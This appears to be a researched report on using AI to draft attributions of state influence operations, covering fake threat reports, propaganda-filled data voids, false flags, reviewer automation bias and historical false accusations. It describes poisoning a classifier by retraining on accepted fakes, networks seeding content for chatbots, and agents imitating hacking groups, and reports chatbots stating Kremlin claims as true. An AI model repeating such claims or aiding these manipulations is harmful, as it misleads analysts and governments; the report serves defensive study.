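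Alethea linked the accounts to known Russian operations with only moderate confidence, based on their behaviour and content, both of which a third party could copy. There is no public evidence that anyone did so here, and the network also posted attacks on Ukraine, NATO and Kamala Harris that match earlier Russian campaigns, so a Russian operation is much more likely. The effect was probably small. The fake Check First video had 18,300 views, and the accounts that engaged with it were probably inauthentic too.

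### Fake threat reports

Offices that monitor large numbers of posts and reports often use a classifier, software that sorts texts into categories, to decide what is worth an analyst's time. Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025), in *False Alarms, Real Damage*, tested whether such software would accept fake texts that resembled security warnings. A specialised classifier wrongly accepted 97% of them as security-related, and ChatGPT-4o wrongly accepted 75%.

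The test was hard because the classifiers saw only the more convincing fakes. Three security professionals had first removed 1,340 of 11,074 texts that didn't look like security content. They kept the other 88%, but their task was to judge resemblance, not to catch fakes.

Some offices retrain their classifier on items that it has accepted and analysts have confirmed. Shafee and colleagues also showed how this can let the damage build up. When they gradually added the successful fakes to the training data, the specialised classifier's score on a combined measure of wrong acceptances and missed reports fell from 0.93 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect. It got worse at recognising both genuine reports and fakes.

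The classifiers tested only whether a text was about security, not whether it was true or who was responsible for anything, so 97% is not the chance that a fake report leads to a false accusation. A false accusation would also require the fake to name a state and the analyst or the drafting model to accept it. The study does show that automatic sorting is a weak first defence, because a text can pass by having the right vocabulary and format.

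### Gaps in coverage

Mass publication works best on subjects that reputable outlets have barely covered, which researchers call data voids. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes tests of chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and sells protection against false claims to AI developers. Every chatbot except DeepSeek correctly blamed Russia for the massacre in Bucha, which the world's press covered heavily. But several repeated a story that a Danish F-16 pilot called Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike on Ukraine. The Danish military said it had no such instructor.

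Much of this material comes from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites that publish tens of thousands of articles a week. Sadeghi believes the network is meant to influence search engines and AI models more than human readers.

A newly discovered influence operation is often a data void, meaning that searches about it return little reliable information. In the first few days, the only pages about a fake research institute may be its own and those of people promoting it. A model that searches the web for background could then read mostly what the operators wrote.

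#### The Global Disinformation Index test

The highest recent figures come from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The non-profit commissioned a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%.

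"Repeated" covers very different answers. When the testers asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude reported that the Russian defence ministry said so, but added that it had found only Russian state media repeating the ministry and no independent confirmation. An intelligence analyst would accept that answer, yet it seems to count towards the 70%. Mistral, asked the same question eight times, gave eight different answers, ranging from stating the capture as fact to saying there was no evidence for it.

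The share of answers that presented the claim as true is more useful. Among answers that repeated a claim, this was 28% for Claude and 48% for Mistral. As a share of all 128 answers, that is:

> Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 20%
>
> Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 34%

Claude searched the web in two ways, and only one of them produced citations, so the testers had to read its answers to work out which sources it had used. If a drafting tool behaved like this, a state-run site could shape a paragraph without appearing in the endnotes.

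The test shows that models which answer questions from the open web can repeat a state's claims when there is little other material on the subject. It does not show whether those claims would change an attribution. The example questions are about events, such as the capture of a village, while an attribution identifies who was behind a set of accounts. An agency can also give its model a fixed file instead of letting it search. Nobody seems to have published a test that adds a false report to such a file and checks whether the model names a different state.

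#### Why other studies found lower rates

*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a much larger audit, which put 6,000 questions about Ukraine to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. An earlier peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 prompts repeatedly to four chatbots in April 2025 and coded 416 answers by hand. NewsGuard's May 2026 audit, *Anthropic’s AI Chatbot Is Leaning More on Russian and Iranian Propaganda Sources* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), asked Claude about pro-Kremlin falsehoods as typical users might.

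| Study | What the questions were about | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Disinformation Index | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70–71% |
| Same test | Same claims | Presenting the claim as true | 20–34% |
| Marchl and colleagues | Pro-Kremlin falsehoods, in typical users' words | Repeating the claim | 15% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives | Agreeing with the narrative | Under 10% |
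| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Widely debunked and very obscure claims | Confirming the claim | 5% |

The choice of questions explains much of the spread in results. The Global Disinformation Index chose topics for their lack of reliable coverage, whereas Greene and Shapiro generated questions from both propaganda and ordinary news. The rate they found was even lower on the news questions. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, almost all to narrow prompts that closely matched Pravda stories.

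Greene and Shapiro attribute the higher figures in earlier work mainly to its small scale. But a small sample alone makes a result less certain in both directions. It takes a skewed choice of questions or a broad definition of "repeating" to push the figure up. The choice of questions does not fully explain the difference, because most of the 13 prompts in the 2025 study were also very specific and its rate was still only 5%. Differences between the models and in how they search probably account for some of the rest.

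The wording of a question can also affect how often a model gets the answer wrong. In a NewsGuard audit in April 2026, Mistral's chatbot had an error rate in English of 50% overall but 60% on questions that treated the false claim as fact, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation*. An analyst who asks a model how State A ran a network, before establishing that it did, is asking the same kind of question.

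The low rates are the better guide for most people's questions about Ukraine, but the high ones may be closer for the first draft of an attribution, because the analyst is asking about something obscure that few independent people have examined. Debunking a claim doesn't always correct chatbots' answers. In March 2026 Armenian fact-checkers exposed fake videos of rock stars criticising the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) reports that when four chatbots were asked months later whether internationally famous artists had criticised him, 11 of 24 answers were a confident yes. The reporters could find no such criticism by the singer whom Claude gave as its main example, though they can't be sure that the fake videos caused the answers.

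#### The proposed exclusion list

The Global Disinformation Index suggests giving models a regularly updated list of sites to ignore. When it tested a list of 191 sites on Claude, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one of the 34 matched answers. But the answers did not improve. Claude agreed with the claim in 10 of the 34 answers under one condition and 13 under the other, a difference too small to mean anything.

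A likely reason, given by Sadeghi, is that the Pravda network mostly republishes claims from Russian state media and other outlets, so a model that can't access one copy may find another. NewsGuard saw this in May 2025, when some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the stories from other unreliable sources.

An exclusion list is particularly awkward for attribution because the suspicious sites are part of the evidence. An analyst can't show that the sites are coordinated if the tool can't read them. It would be better to label each site and let the model use it as evidence of what the operators published, but not as evidence that their claims are true. But the labels would rest on earlier attributions, so if someone had wrongly tied a site to Russia, that mistake would carry over into every new case involving the site.

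### Does AI make false flags easier?

The argument that it does has four steps:

1. Analysts recognise operators partly by their habits, such as their techniques, wording and favourite themes.
2. Published threat reports describe those habits in detail.
3. AI can imitate the habits cheaply.
4. Analysts, or the models that assist them, do not allow enough for imitation.

The first two steps are plainly true, and people exploited them before language models existed. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (2024) lists planted false clues among the main obstacles to identifying hacking groups, which sometimes borrow tools associated with another group or country.

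The strongest evidence for the third step comes from *Synthetic APTs*, which gave AI agents the public profiles of five state-linked hacking groups and ran the agents against AI defenders in simulated networks. All ten runs on a company network succeeded, and 55–80% of the techniques the agents used in those runs appeared in the profile of the group they were imitating. The paper concludes that analysts could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups.

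That conclusion goes further than the results support. A 70% match with one group's profile means little if the same techniques also match a rival's profile at 65%, and most groups share most of their techniques. In eight of the ten successful runs, the agents also used the same trick, which was in none of the profiles and would make an investigator suspicious. All ten runs on a better-protected military network failed. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which supplies security AI, and the agents came from the company's system.

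Models do seem bad at the fourth step. Meng and colleagues tested whether models could spot false flags, scoring them from 0 to 1 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. GPT-5 scored 0.68, GPT-4o 0.53 and the other general-purpose models between 0.44 and 0.67. They also found that conflicting reports contributed to 25% of the general-purpose models' errors across all tasks, while deliberately reused clues contributed to only 3%. The second figure may be low because planted clues were rare in the material.

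A little imitation can greatly reduce the value of a clue. Suppose a certain habit appears in 60% of State A's operations and in 5% of everyone else's. The likelihood ratio is 12, which would raise a 20% suspicion of State A to 75%. Now suppose that one in ten of the other operators copies the habit on purpose. It would then appear in this share of their operations:

> 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%

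The ratio falls to about 4, and the suspicion rises only to 51%. An analyst who ignored the imitators would be far too confident. But the figure is just as low when State A really is responsible, so the possibility of false flags also protects guilty states. State A might gain from a widespread belief that anyone can fake its style, even if hardly anyone does.

#### What is hard to fake

The usual reply is that serious attributions don't rest on style. To fake a payment from State A's contractor, an impostor would have to control the contractor's account or build a convincing substitute, and the bank's records might lead back to the impostor. An intercepted order from a ministry would be even harder to plant. The Cipher Brief argues that false flags in cyberspace may be meant to weaken public confidence in attribution, and with it the political will to respond, rather than to fool intelligence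 services, which can see more than the technical traces. Alethea's fake experts fit that purpose well.

Experienced analysts also expect deception. *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises* (2015), a paper on hacking contests, treats it as a hypothesis that an analyst must examine. But the paper also describes planted evidence as a much greater danger after a cyberattack than in other kinds of warfare, which weakens part of the reply. Some technical evidence is much easier to forge than the rest. An impostor can easily use a Russian registrar or leave a Russian-language comment in a file. Even the shared analytics account that tied some websites to RT is better for ruling out coincidence than forgery, because anyone can copy the analytics code from a public web page.

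The reply is therefore strongest for governments and platforms, which can check payments, account records and intercepts. It is much weaker for outside research groups, which rely heavily on what an operation publishes, the evidence that AI can imitate most easily. Their conclusions can also reach governments when an agency's drafting tool collects their reports.

AI probably makes it easier to produce the simpler parts of a false flag, including fluent text in the right language, invented people and a familiar style. None of these studies documents an AI-built false flag that misled a government, and the Alabama operatives ran theirs without language models. The more immediate danger may come from analysts using AI to summarize evidence. Experienced analysts often notice deception through small details that do not fit, such as a clue that is too obvious or an idiom that no native speaker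 would use. A model that condenses the file to its main points is likely to drop those details, so the analyst may never see a reason to be suspicious.

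## Whether reviewers and checking tools catch the errors

The usual safeguard against errors in AI drafts is to have a person check the draft before anyone acts on it. Its value depends on how often reviewers notice mistakes. Reviewers at ENISA and West Midlands Police let errors through. Experiments with planted errors can measure how often that happens, which isn't possible from two known failures.

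### Automation bias in security decisions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied it in a military setting by surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft as belonging to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

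Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Some of these changes were improvements because the advice was often right, so the rates measure deference more than error.

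In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first survey. This time they counted wrong advice separately. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%, including rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the predicted rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

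Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make excessive distrust a bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure is probably inflated. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect this many rounds with AI advice:

> 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560

The 45% is calculated from a total of 1,592, so that total seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the advice.

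The cadets' results are encouraging, though the groups took the survey three years apart and differed in more than military training. The task was also less demanding than reviewing an attribution would be. In the easier rounds, participants could see the aircraft and a guide to the right answer, and they gave their own answer before receiving advice. Someone reviewing an AI draft has more time, but usually reads the conclusion first and may not have access to the evidence.

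### Professionals reviewing AI output

Most studies of professionals come from medicine. The one closest to reviewing a report is PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, in which doctors checked AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Some drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions, and on average the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts.

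Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but even very experienced reviewers miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

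People who make a mistake after wrong AI advice would sometimes have made it anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a trial in which the AI also ran in the background for doctors who could not see it, so their errors can be compared with those of doctors who could. When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), and doctors who did not see it did so in 19 of 47 (40%). At the 40% rate, about 21 of the 29 errors would have happened without the AI, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

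Small errors are harder to notice than large ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that were deliberately wrong. They detected 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. Reviewers of an attribution are probably more likely to miss that "state-shaped" was changed to "state-coordinated" than that the wrong country was named.

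Human review can work well in the right conditions. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a clinician who was in the room presumably remembers much of what the note should contain, while the reviewer of an attribution has no such memory to compare the draft with.

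Real errors will also be rarer than the planted ones in these experiments. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people were more likely to follow wrong advice from a system that was nearly always right. A better drafting tool could therefore make reviewers less alert. Suppose a new model cuts the share of faulty drafts from 10% to 2%, while the share of faults that reviewers miss rises from 50% to 80%. The share of drafts with an undetected fault still falls, from 5% to 1.6%. The agency is better off, but it would be wrong to count on its reviewers, who now catch only one fault in five.

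### Why an attribution is harder to check than a link

A reviewer can tell in seconds whether a link works, but checking an attribution means opening the source, which may be classified or proprietary, and judging whether it supports the claim. If a draft has 40 references and each takes 15 minutes to read properly, just reading them takes ten hours.

It is difficult to judge whether a source supports a sentence, because a description can turn into an interpretation with no obvious error. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) gives the example of a surveillance report that a suspected spy drove through stop lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. If an AI tool writes that the suspect drove "evasively", it has added a judgement about motive. Similarly, an AI tool could turn "the accounts posted the same link within five minutes" into "the accounts coordinated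 their posts". A reviewer who opens the source will find the posts and may accept the sentence.

To find circular reporting, the reviewer must compare the sources with one another as well as with the draft. Twenty sources make 190 pairs, any of which could share an origin, and reviewers are unlikely to check them all.

Omissions are even harder for reviewers to catch, because nothing in the draft prompts them to look for what is missing. If a suspect is missing from the file as well as the draft, only a reviewer who knows the region will think of it.

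These difficulties probably worsen automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. It also reports that showing the AI's reasons does not consistently help and can increase trust in wrong advice. A drafting tool that writes a persuasive rationale for each judgement could therefore make review less effective.

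### Tools that check drafts

Software can do some of this work by splitting a draft into claims, finding the relevant source passages and asking a language model whether they support each claim. The models make mistakes in both directions. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison with human raters, GPT-5 caught 68% of ungrounded answers but also rejected 27% of acceptable ones. Suppose a tool with those error rates checks 100 claims, five of which are unsupported:

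> Real errors flagged: 5 × 0.68 ≈ 3
>
> False alarms: 95 × 0.27 ≈ 26

The reviewer would have to work through about 29 warnings to find three errors, and the tool would miss two more. Those rates are for whole answers and an older model, so a current tool checking single claims may do much better. But false alarms will outnumber real errors whenever errors are rare and the tool is even moderately oversensitive.

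Running several tools finds more errors than running one. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. He did not measure false alarms, so the 93 combined finds may have come with many useless warnings.

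How many errors an AI reviewer catches depends heavily on the model it uses. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports a similar test with 357 errors in astrophysics and machine learning papers. The strongest systems found 57–73% of the subtlest errors, but the weakest ones, which used open-weight models, missed most errors even when they were blatant. An agency that wants to run a downloadable model on a closed network should therefore test that model before using it.

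An overall quality score is a poor substitute for checking a report's claims. *DREAM* (2026) inserted circular arguments and unsupported claims into research reports while keeping the prose fluent. An existing automatic grader lowered its scores by only about 9% on average and often scored the flawed version higher than the original. The paper's own grader, which examines the reasoning separately, lowered its scores by about 40%.

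### IARPA's REASON programme

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online), the best-known attempt to build such a tool for intelligence analysts. IARPA's *REASON* compares the planned software to a grammar checker for evidence and reasoning. While an analyst writes a report, the software should suggest evidence the analyst has not considered, including contrary evidence, and help determine which explanation has the strongest support. IARPA did not intend it to write the report.

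IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) set out a plan for nearly four years of research, with an independent team to test whether the software improved reports. Bids were due in May 2023, so the work should run into 2027. IARPA does not seem to have published any results, and its programme manager said at the start that success was not guaranteed. REASON shows that the agencies take the problem seriously, but it provides no evidence yet that software can solve it.

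IARPA says the programme might prevent cases like that of "Curveball", the informant who fabricated nearly all the US intelligence on Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons facilities. According to the official inquiry IARPA quotes, analysts discounted or ignored contrary evidence, and nobody told policymakers about the evidence of his fabrications. Software like REASON could have shown an analyst the contrary evidence again, but it could not have made the analyst give it due weight or made a manager report it.

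### AI as a check on human analysts

People make many mistakes that AI can find. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on published AI research papers. People examined its 316 warnings about 60 of those papers and confirmed 263 (83%) as mistakes, more than four per paper. They rated 86 of these as more substantive. The checker found only 60% of planted mistakes and 54% of faulty cross-references. Attributions written by human analysts would probably benefit from AI checking too.

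AI could also help analysts weigh rival explanations. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a tool that lists each piece of evidence and marks whether it supports or undermines two competing judgements. In a demonstration with five public reports on the supply of rare-earth magnets, most of the evidence fitted both judgements about equally. An ordinary summary would have listed findings for each side without revealing this. In attribution work, such a list could show that the evidence against State A fits a private marketing firm just as well. The demonstration did not test whether analysts reach better conclusions with the tool.

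Whether AI advice helps overall depends on how often it is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct support made an accurate decision ten times as likely (probably meaning ten times the odds), while wrong support made people less accurate than they were alone. If, for example, right advice adds 10 percentage points to accuracy and wrong advice subtracts 40, the AI has to be right 80% of the time to break even. GPT-5 named the right hacking group in only 39% of the anonymised cases in *AthenaBench*, so an analyst who deferred to it on that task could easily do worse than one working alone.

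No published trial seems to have compared how well analysts attribute operations with and without AI. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) is, by its own account, the first investigation of whether language models are feasible for intelligence analysis at all. A better example of such a comparison comes from medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial comparing doctors who had a language model with doctors who had only conventional resources.

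A fair trial of attribution would randomly assign analysts to work with or without AI on the same files, with the same deadline. The organisers would need to know who was responsible for each operation, so some operations would have to be simulated. Some files should contain too little evidence to name anyone. Graders should not know which reports used AI. They should count false accusations, overstated state involvement and missed culprits separately, because an AI that made analysts more cautious would reduce the first two and increase the third.

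The AI should make mistakes at its natural rate, because planting errors in half the drafts would put reviewers on guard. The primary care trial shows that it is useful to run the AI in the background for the unassisted group too, since organisers could then tell which wrong accusations came from the AI and which from a misleading file.

Planted defects would still be useful in a separate test of reviewers. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) offers a good method. Its researchers took analysis reports from security operations centres, the teams that monitor networks for attacks, and kept the evidence and conclusions but removed the explanation connecting them. An AI draft could similarly list server records and make an accusation without explaining how the records support it.

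### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Error it could stop | What could still get through | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source passage stored with every claim | Invented, misread or overstated sources | Caveats elsewhere in the source, circular reporting, false sources | A large gain in one test, on computing reports |
| Actor names withheld during collection | Searching only for evidence against a favourite suspect | Names that the model adds later from memory | No controlled test |
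| A second analysis by people who have not seen the draft | Reviewers adopting the draft's conclusion | Mistakes that both sets of analysts make; bad sources that both use | Indirect, from medicine |
| Disclosure of AI use | None directly | Anything reviewers do not go on to check | A label alone seems to change little, but specific warnings helped doctors |
| A human decision before publication | Any error the decision-maker notices | Errors that the draft does not reveal | Mixed, from medicine |

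McMahon, a US intelligence analyst, recommends that AI tools cite original documents, quote their exact words and separate facts from characterisations. The closest test of this idea is *REPORT-OPS* (2026), which concerns reports on supercomputer operations. An automatic gate that checks claims for suitable evidence raised the system's score for evidence discipline from 41% to 90%. But in a separate test of explanations, organising the evidence into structured records raised accuracy only from 31% to 34%, and none of the reports passed. Storing source passages can therefore make claims easy to trace without making the argument sound.

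Withholding actor names has the weakest support. In Dimyanoglu's system, hiding the question from the collecting agent did not keep APT41 out of the report. A stricter version would replace every name with a code until analysts had judged the strength of the evidence, but a search without names could miss useful reports about the real culprit.

The mammogram results suggest that a second analysis would help if the analysts had not seen the AI's draft. Radiologists were right about 80% of the time when they were not given a wrong suggestion, so a colleague who had not seen it would usually have disagreed with it. In the primary care trial, however, when the AI was wrong, doctors who had not seen its suggestion still made the same mistake 40% of the time, so agreement between two separate analyses is not proof. The second team also has to work from the original evidence, because an AI summary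 would pass on the same omissions. Repeating the analysis this way roughly doubles the work, which an agency could justify for an accusation against a government but not for every report on fake accounts.

The aircraft experiments give little support for the idea that disclosing the use of AI makes reviewers more careful. Cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from AI (6.5% of rounds) as after advice from a human (6.1%). In the nine-country survey, people followed a partly tested AI more readily than a partly tested human. Information about testing had more effect on the cadets, who changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not. A notice giving the tool's error rate on similar reports would probably be more useful than the label "prepared with AI".

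Warnings about individual cases may be better still. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training reviewed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors were also told how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and saw a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors, though the true gain could plausibly be from 1 to 14 points. The trial cannot show which of the two cues helped.

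A human decision before publication can stop more than factual errors, since an official can also decide to name a country instead of a government, or to wait. As a way of finding errors, it works better after other checks than alone. If a reviewer misses 67% of errors, as the doctors did with patient messages, and a checking tool misses 40%, the share that gets past both is:

> 0.67 × 0.40 ≈ 0.27, or 27%

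The calculation assumes that reviewers and checking tools miss different errors. They probably miss many of the same omissions, so a dropped "possibly" or an unmentioned suspect would get past both more often than calculated.

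## What a false accusation does between states

An error that every reviewer misses is still confined to an internal document. It can damage relations with another country only after officials adopt the mistaken judgement, publish it and act on it, and someone could still stop it at each of those steps.

### From draft to dispute

| Step | Who could stop an error | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
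| An agency adopts the draft's judgement | Reviewers who can see the original evidence | They check that sources exist but not what the sources support |
| Officials decide whether to publish | Ministers and advisers, who can ask how the agency knows | They see only the conclusion, or a leak leaves them no time |
| The government makes the accusation | Allies it asks for support | They may rely on the same source |
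| It imposes sanctions, expels diplomats or drops an agreement | Officials who choose the response | Backing down would now be embarrassing |
| The accused state replies | Anyone willing to test the denial | Guilty states also issue denials |

The decision to publish an accusation matters most, because until then an agency can correct a mistake privately. Politics affects that decision as much as evidence does. In 2016 the US government waited until October to blame Russia publicly for hacking Democratic Party emails, and until after the election to impose sanctions. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the Obama administration had held back partly because it feared appearing to help one candidate and partly because its information was incomplete.

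German officials were also selective about making public accusations. In September 2021 they blamed Russian military intelligence for the Ghostwriter campaign, but they did not publicly blame a foreign state for the fake nude pictures of Annalena Baerbock, the Green candidate for chancellor. Russian state media had spread attacks on her, but so had many Germans, and accusing Russia could have looked like an attempt to discredit her domestic critics.

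A government can also leave the accusation to someone else. During the pandemic, the EU's diplomatic service published reports that blamed Russia and China for coordinated disinformation, so member states did not have to make the accusation themselves. EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit research group, urged caution because most of the false claims came from inside the EU. Sharing an accusation lowers the political risk for each government, but no single government then has to defend the evidence. If the judgement is wrong, 27 countries may appear to have confirmed it.

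### The Zinoviev letter

In August 1924 Britain's first Labour government signed treaties with the Soviet Union, one of which involved a government guarantee for a loan from British banks. The other parties denounced the policy, according to *Red scare*, an account by the Conservative peer and historian Lexden. Ramsay MacDonald was both prime minister and foreign secretary. His government lost a confidence vote on 8 October, and an election followed.

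The next day the headquarters of the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) received an English translation of a letter from its station in Riga. The letter, supposedly written by Grigori Zinoviev, head of the Communist International, the Soviet body that promoted revolution abroad, told British communists to campaign for the treaties while stirring up revolt in the armed forces. The station got the text from a still unidentified agent, and only copies of copies survive (The Spectator, *Did the notorious Zinoviev letter ever exist?*, 2018).

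SIS made no effort to authenticate the letter, but sent copies to other departments with a note calling its authenticity "undoubted", according to *Official*, a news story in The Independent about a later inquiry. The Washington Times (2018) recounts that the Foreign Office then asked SIS whether the letter was genuine and accepted its answer. This apparent check was not independent, because SIS had supplied the letter.

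SIS appeared to have a second source, an agent called Finney who reported on a meeting of British communists. But the historian Christopher Andrew examined the files and found that Finney's report did not contain the supposed confirmation, according to Spartacus Educational's *Zinoviev Letter*. Citing a real source that does not support the claim is also the most dangerous error in an AI draft, and in this case a reader of Finney's report could have caught it.

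While campaigning, MacDonald warned that any protest to Moscow "must be well-founded". Officials prepared one anyway. A minute quoted in Prospect's *A short history of (alleged) political collusion with Moscow* called publicity Britain's "best and only defence". On 24 October the Foreign Office learned that a newspaper had a copy of the letter and would print it the next morning. It sent the protest to the Soviet embassy that day, in MacDonald's name but without his signature, and gave the protest and the letter to the press two hours later. The *Daily Mail* accused "Socialists' Masters" of plotting civil war in its headline.

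The Soviet envoy, Christian Rakovsky, replied on 25 October in the first of his collected notes (Rakovsky 1925, *Notes diplomatiques*). He called the letter a gross forgery, which it very probably was, but he argued the point badly, claiming for example that the organisation never called itself the "Third Communist International". *Turned Down*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, records that Austen Chamberlain, foreign secretary in the Conservative government that took office after the election, answered that official Soviet publications disproved this. A wrongly accused state may know that it is innocent without knowing what is wrong with the evidence, and if it guesses, it gives the accuser something to refute.

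The British government had two more chances to correct the mistake. A committee of MacDonald's outgoing cabinet reported on 4 November that it could reach no positive conclusion on whether the letter was genuine. No department had seen the original, and people habitually passed off forged Russian documents for political purposes, according to The National Archives' *Cabinet committee statement on the authenticity of the Zinoviev letter*. The new government's committee decided that the letter was genuine. The home secretary told Parliament so in December but refused to publish the evidence, according to Papers Past's *The Zinovieff Letter*. Three years later Chamberlain still called the evidence conclusive, while admitting that the cabinet had never had the original, according to Hansard's *Zinovieff Letter*.

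Gill Bennett, a former chief historian of the Foreign Office, carried out the fullest later investigation, using British and Russian archives for her 1999 report, *A most extraordinary and mysterious business*. She concluded that the letter was almost certainly a forgery, probably by White Russians, the exiled opponents of the Bolsheviks. She could not prove who wrote it and found no evidence of an organised plot by SIS or the Foreign Office. But according to The Independent's *The truth about Churchill's spy chief and the Zinoviev Letter*, she later found that Desmond Morton, the SIS officer who received the letter, had covered up evidence that it was a fake.

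The forgery caused the diplomatic protest, since MacDonald's government wanted the treaties and otherwise had no reason to start a quarrel with Moscow days before an election. The forgery is much less likely to have destroyed the treaties. Bennett writes in *The enduring mystery of the Zinoviev Letter* (Engelsberg Ideas) that the Conservatives "were always going to win", and they had opposed the treaties before anyone in London had seen the letter.

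The new ministers' own words also suggest that the letter's authenticity made little difference to their policy, and that the letter was mostly a pretext for rejecting the treaties. On 14 November Winston Churchill, who had just joined the cabinet, wrote to Chamberlain that the government would probably have to declare the letter authentic within days. According to Langworth's *Churchill and the Red Scare*, he considered it merely part of a general policy of propaganda. The committee meant to decide whether the letter was authentic met three days later. Chamberlain then rejected the treaties in one note and dealt with the letter in another, calling it a "fair specimen" of Soviet propaganda. In March 1925 he told Parliament that Britain had never explained to Moscow why it objected to the treaties and saw no purpose in doing so (Hansard, 1925).

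### The hack of Qatar's news agency

In the early hours of 24 May 2017, the website of Qatar's state news agency published remarks in which the emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani, supposedly called Iran an "Islamic power", praised Hamas and doubted that President Trump would last in office. Qatar announced within 45 minutes that the report was false. Saudi government outlets kept broadcasting it, and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and Egypt banned Qatari media.

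On 5 June the four countries cut relations with Qatar and began a blockade. *Political Warfare with Other Means* (Chua, 2018), an analysis in a US military journal, reports that they closed their airspace and ports to Qatari traffic, that Saudi Arabia shut Qatar's only land border, and that Qatari citizens had 14 days to leave. The four later issued 13 demands, including that Qatar close the broadcaster Al Jazeera. The dispute lasted until January 2021.

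American officials gave two different accounts of the hack. On 6 June they told CNN that intelligence pointed to Russian hackers, according to WTVR's *US suspects Russian hackers planted fake news behind Qatar crisis* (2017). They did not know whether the hackers were criminals or worked for the security services, but they described a Russian goal of dividing America's allies, and one remarked that "not much happens in that country without the blessing of the government". They had therefore attributed a motive to the Russian state before establishing that it was involved. The Kremlin replied that there was "zero" evidence, according to DW's *Russia* (2017).

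On 16 July the *Washington Post* reported that US officials now blamed the UAE. Newly analysed intelligence showed that senior Emirati officials had discussed the plan on 23 May, according to The Independent's reprint of the story, *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*. The US officials did not know whether the UAE had carried out the hack or paid someone else to do it. They also said their working theory since the hack had been that Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Egypt or some combination of them was responsible, which is hard to reconcile with what CNN had heard in June.

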